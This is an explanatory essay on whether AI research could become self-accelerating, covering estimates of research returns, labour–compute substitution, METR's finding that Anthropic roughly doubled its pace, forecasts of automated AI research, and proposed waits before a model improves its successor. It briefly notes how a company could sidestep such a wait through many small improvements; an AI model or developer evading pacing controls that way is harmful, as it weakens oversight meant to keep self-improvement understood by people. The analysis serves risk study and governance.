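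New abilities are harder to count than gains in efficiency. Forethought proposed counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the thinking an AI produces as doubling its efficiency would. This is the right scale for feedback, for the same reason that design work is a better measure than transistors, but nobody has measured past improvements on it. Forethought judged that estimates based on efficiency alone probably understate progress, because companies have gained more from new abilities than from doing old tasks more cheaply.

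Measured progress can also depend on scale. Erdil and colleagues noted that a new algorithm may save more computing on large problems than on small ones. For example, suppose an old method needs n² steps to sort n items, and a new one needs n multiplied by the base-two logarithm of n:

| Items | Steps with the old method | Steps with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
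| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |

Both rows describe the same discovery. If you had tested it on a thousand items one year and a million items a few years later, you would have recorded a 500-fold gain in efficiency, although nobody had improved the algorithm in between.

AI developers have used much larger computers over time, so a lot of what they record as better software may be old ideas that only help at a larger scale. If so, an estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers will be too high for a project with fixed computing power, because its problems can't keep growing. A single efficiency figure also hides differences between problems. Forethought cited a study of algorithms in general, which found that for very large problems, close to half the families of algorithms had hardly improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency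 in less than a year on average.

Epoch AI saw a related warning in the fact that software and hardware had historically improved at similar rates. Faster computers may let researchers try ideas they couldn't test before. If so, software progress would slow when hardware stopped improving, even with many more researchers. But hardware may keep improving. Epoch AI thought hyperbolic growth was much easier to get from software and hardware together than from software alone, and it didn't think the data gave strong evidence that software alone could produce it.

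### How far above or below 1

Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and its size determines how quickly that happens. Forethought gave examples in which the first doubling after AI takes over all the research lasts a month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These examples ignore that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If a is below 1, the doubling times would lengthen or shorten more gradually.

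In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the earlier estimates for limits on computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their values for r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they estimate the chance that progress would speed up at about 60 per cent.

That percentage follows almost directly from the range. They gave equal weight to equal ratios, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. On that basis, about 58 per cent of the range is above 1. The figure is a judgement about how far the evidence might be wrong, and it would change with different ends for the range.

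In the model, software has a ceiling, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at that ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress stops speeding up. With a ceiling ten billion times the starting level, this happens once software has improved about 46-fold. Progress then slows, though from a much faster pace than today's.

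This is one way to let recalcitrance change as the system improves, as Bostrom expected. But Davidson and Houlden had little evidence for the shape of the decline or the height of the ceiling, which they put anywhere between a million and ten thousand trillion times the starting level.

The model also includes an initial jump in the speed of software progress, when AI replaces the human researchers. Davidson and Houlden guessed that this would make progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would deliver more than three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would deliver more than ten years' worth. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and didn't put much faith in the exact numbers. They also thought its forecasts were more conservative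 than the takeoffs of days or weeks that Bostrom had considered plausible.

Critics have put r lower. According to a summary of the EA Forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for the computing power that research uses cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. The post proposes experiments in place of more estimates from growth rates. One would randomly assign different computing budgets to research teams, which would avoid the problem that successful projects attract more resources. Another would test how much of the recent improvement in software comes from better data.

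All these estimates come from research that people did, and AI researchers might work quite differently. A commenter on the January 2026 post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* accepted this for the later stages of a takeoff but not for the start, because early AI researchers may resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. If the returns to human research are too low to start a takeoff, that is evidence against the early compounding a takeoff would need. The commenter expected better evidence soon, as AI takes over more of the research and the returns to its work become measurable.

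## 2025 and 2026: how much optimisation power AI supplies

By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so people could start to estimate how much it contributed to its own improvement. But AI research also requires computing power to test ideas, and an AI that does the work of a thousand engineers doesn't increase the number of available chips a thousandfold.

### Labour and computing power

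A team might have 100 ideas a month for training better models but only enough chips to test 20 of them. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, the team can still test only 20. The team may choose better ideas or invent tests that need fewer chips, but it probably won't make progress ten times as fast.

Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula. If labour and computing power have equal weights, it is

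> Effective effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and C is computing power, each measured relative to its starting level, so effective effort starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 0, neither can replace the other, so the scarcer one limits effective effort. The formula is undefined when σ is 1, because ρ is then zero, but as σ approaches 1, effective effort approaches √(L × C).

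With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. If labour rises a thousandfold and computing power stays fixed, the sum in brackets is ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 1 = 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1 gives 1.998, so a thousand times the labour only about doubles the effort.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
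| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

An elasticity of 2 gives a little over twice as much effort as an elasticity of 0.5 when labour increases tenfold, and 133 times as much when it increases a thousandfold. We may therefore learn little from the early stages of automation about how far it can go.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing power and scientists, then tested other values. Company spending can provide evidence about the elasticity. If it is 1, companies spend a fixed share of their budgets on computing, whatever its price. If it is higher, the share rises as computing gets cheaper, and if it is lower, the share falls.

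In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at leading AI companies, using data on four of them from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that one could hardly replace the other.

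Both answers can come from the same data. Suppose computing becomes 20 times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by using 400 times as much of it per researcher. Since 400 is 20 squared, the elasticity is 2. But suppose also that a test on a model of the largest size now takes 400 times as much computing as before. Each test has then become 20 times as expensive relative to pay, but the company can run only as many per researcher as before, so the elasticity measured in tests is 0.

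The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers have to test their ideas at full scale. If methods that work on small models usually work on large ones, the baseline model is more accurate. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on pay and research computing, and hoped to settle the question with randomised experiments.

For technological research in general, Forethought used a formula with an elasticity of 1 and gave mental labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American research spending. A thousand times as much labour would then give about 126 times as much effort. That share may be too high for AI companies, which need many chips. Epoch AI had earlier observed that software and hardware improved at similar rates, which also suggests that computing power may be more of a constraint than the formula assumes.

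Better judgement can replace some experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled a searcher that picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, the chance of testing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. Here is how much faster a searcher with a β of 0.9 finds useful ideas than one with a β of 0.1:

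| Share of ideas that are useful | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half | 1.7 times |
| One in ten | 4.8 times |
| One in a thousand | 8.9 times |

The speed-up can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times, however rare the useful ideas are. In Luuk's simulations, even a searcher with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. However, a more intelligent searcher in the model can't design shorter tests or think of ideas that aren't already on the list. Luuk also accepted that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, where tests can be very quick.

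Research labour also consists of different tasks, some of which AI may not be able to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a field where tasks can't easily replace each other. Progress in AI then lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can handle, and it reduces the number of tasks that need a person. Say that researchers spend equal time on ten essential tasks, and AI starts doing nine of them instantly. Everybody can move to the tenth task, so research goes ten times as fast. Making the AI more efficient won't raise that limit, but teaching it the tenth task will.

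### The crossover as a doubling of pace

Nobody can directly observe how much optimisation power AI supplies, but under two assumptions you can work it out from the pace of progress. The first is that the contributions of people and AI simply add up. The second is that recalcitrance is fixed, so that the pace is proportional to the total effort. If AI makes progress m times as fast as people would alone, people supply 1 unit of effort out of every m:

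> AI's share of the effort = 1 − 1/m

| Speed-up from AI | AI's share |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

AI therefore reaches Bostrom's crossover when it doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will meet it when its models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI's own research is a plausible cause.

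The formula requires comparing progress with and without AI at the same moment. A comparison between this year and an earlier one also includes the effects of new staff, new chips and any change in the difficulty of the work. If the work has become 1.5 times as hard and the pace has still doubled, total effort has tripled. If people's effort hasn't changed, AI now supplies two thirds of the total.

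The contributions of AI and people may not add up to the total either, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the credit. For example, if AI writes the code and people choose the experiments, removing the AI might halve the pace, while removing the people might stop the work.

Crowding also matters, because adding research effort speeds up progress less than proportionally. In the records of the chess program Stockfish, doubling the number of tests raised the pace by only about 31 per cent. If AI research works like that, then once AI has made progress 1.3 times as fast, the research input has doubled and AI supplies half of it.

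Finally, doubling the pace of software research alone wouldn't meet Bostrom's condition for the crossover, which also covers other improvements such as better chips.

### Trials, surveys and tests

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps workers is to decide at random which tasks they can use it for, as METR did in a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower, as METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) recalls in an analysis of research at Anthropic. He attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI.

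The trial tested AI from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. By 2026, according to Kwa, developers were so keen to use AI that METR couldn't run another randomised trial to measure the gain.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much more value they created with AI. On average, they reported creating around twice as much. This can differ from how much faster they worked. If AI lets a researcher build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, the task goes 40 times as fast. But the researcher might never have built the dashboard by hand, and it may be worth little more than an hour of other work.

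Anthropic has surveyed its own staff too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Testing the models themselves avoids this problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less, so METR needed harder ones as models improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on the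 original tasks, the length leading models could complete had doubled about every four months, and that METR's update found some abilities still growing exponentially.

Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on such judgement, AI's share of the effort could grow much more slowly than the length of the tasks it can complete.

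### Code written and progress made

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each of them got done. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that coding and other work combine with an elasticity of 1:

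> Gain in research output = 8^½ = 2.83

The assumed elasticity has little effect on the estimate of research output. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would shift most of their time to other work, so AI would need to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. Their research output would rise to 2.75 times its earlier level. At an elasticity of 3, they would spend nearly all their time coding, AI would need to make it only 4.2 times as fast, and output would rise to 3.07 times.

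That is still the output of researchers and not the pace of research, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace rises with labour to the power 0.55:

| Stage | Gain | Gain if AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 times | 4.4 times as much useful code |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
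| Overall pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The last column uses the central estimate from METR's 2025 trial of how much more code developers wrote for a task when they could use AI. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.22 to 2.57 times. AI may also make code so easy to write that researchers produce some that isn't very useful. Kwa noticed this among his colleagues, some of whom had built web pages and diagrams they would never have made by hand. He estimated a gain of about 2.5 times in research output, but stressed that others at METR disagreed.

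Anthropic itself was more cautious at first. In April 2026 it said AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. In the public version of an August document, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

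### The doubling at Anthropic

After an eleven-week investigation between August and October 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

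The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

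METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. (Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale makes AI's part 2^0.8, or 1.74.) By the formula for the crossover, a speed-up of 1.7 means that AI supplies about 41 per cent of the effort, rather than 80 per cent.

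The estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI has reached the crossover, the point where it supplies half of the optimisation power. If AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the total speed-up, its share was about 19 per cent if that speed-up was 1.3 and about 58 per cent if it was 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping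 other developers.

The results for unreleased models are especially important because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one sudden jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the scores of internal models rule that out. However, gaining twice as many points a year means that progress has doubled only if a point represents the same amount of progress throughout the scale.

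Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its policy. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

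### From faster progress back to labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra works backwards in three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times because the estimates are uncertain.
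2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and combine with an elasticity of 1, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to rise between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more help to keep up the pace, so Cotra guesses that the gain in labour is now about ten times.

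Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure but no more reliable than other self-reports. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less.

AI's share of the effort then depends on where you measure it:

| What AI speeds up | Speed-up | AI's share by the formula |
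|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | 50% |
| Software progress | 2.5 to 3 times | 60–67% |
| Research labour | About 10 times | 90% |

On these figures, AI passed the crossover for research labour well before it doubled overall progress. Bostrom's definition of optimisation power as design effort fits labour best, but he also counted buying computers as effort, which is a reason to use overall progress instead. People could therefore agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether the crossover has happened.

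Cotra's figure of ten is also much higher than Kwa's 2.5. In Cotra's model, multiplying labour by 2.5 would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. AI may have improved a lot between the spring, when Anthropic counted the code, and October. Kwa also left out any help with work other than coding. But Cotra's estimate is very sensitive to the exponent on labour, which nobody has measured well.

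### Forecasts from the speed-up

A speed-up of 1.7 surprised Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 per cent. They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

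Their methods give a range of dates. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending workers' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because it implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of those runs.

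In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the automation of coding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from how quickly "uplift minus one" doubles. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. If the same idea is applied to overall progress, m − 1 is AI's effort as a multiple of everyone else's. It would have risen from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, it would reach 1 (the crossover) less than two months later.

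This extrapolation rests on two uncertain figures and ignores changes in recalcitrance, but it shows why the forecasters care about how fast AI's contribution is growing as well as how large it is. If the speed-up had been 1.5 in May instead of 1.2, the same extrapolation would put the crossover more than six months away.

### Waiting before AI works on its successor

Governments or companies could slow a takeoff by limiting how much AI contributes to AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a speed limit as one of five principles for legislation. Its purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human intervention or understanding. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a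 government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic will experiment with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable.

While the company waits to use a new model, it still has its researchers, chips and older models. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast and the new one would make it twice as fast, waiting lowers the pace by 15 per cent. The company then loses about two days of progress in a 14-day wait and about two weeks in a 90-day wait. The loss grows over a series of models because each improvement starts helping with the next one later.

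Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect over a whole takeoff with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland called that generous, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

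A fixed wait should matter more as AI gets faster. With a 14-day wait, the company is using the previous model about 8 per cent of the time if a new one arrives every six months, and all of the time if one arrives every two weeks. Luuk's simulations of searches with mandatory authorisation delays gave a similar result. In digital work, the delays cut a highly intelligent searcher's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

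The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he considers a self-improving AI that needs six more generations to become dangerously capable. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

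Lifland welcomed the experiment, partly as practice, but also wanted a much longer slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe, and that the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long alone. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits, but he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety.

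The AI Futures Project also favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would limit both experiments and the number of AI researchers a company could run. It would work less well the more easily labour can substitute for computing power, because companies could then make up for some of the lost experiments with more intelligent AI.

Anthropic also announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Unlike the waiting period, this delay doesn't stop AI from contributing to research, because Anthropic can keep using the models it already has. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought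 the true figure was slightly higher.
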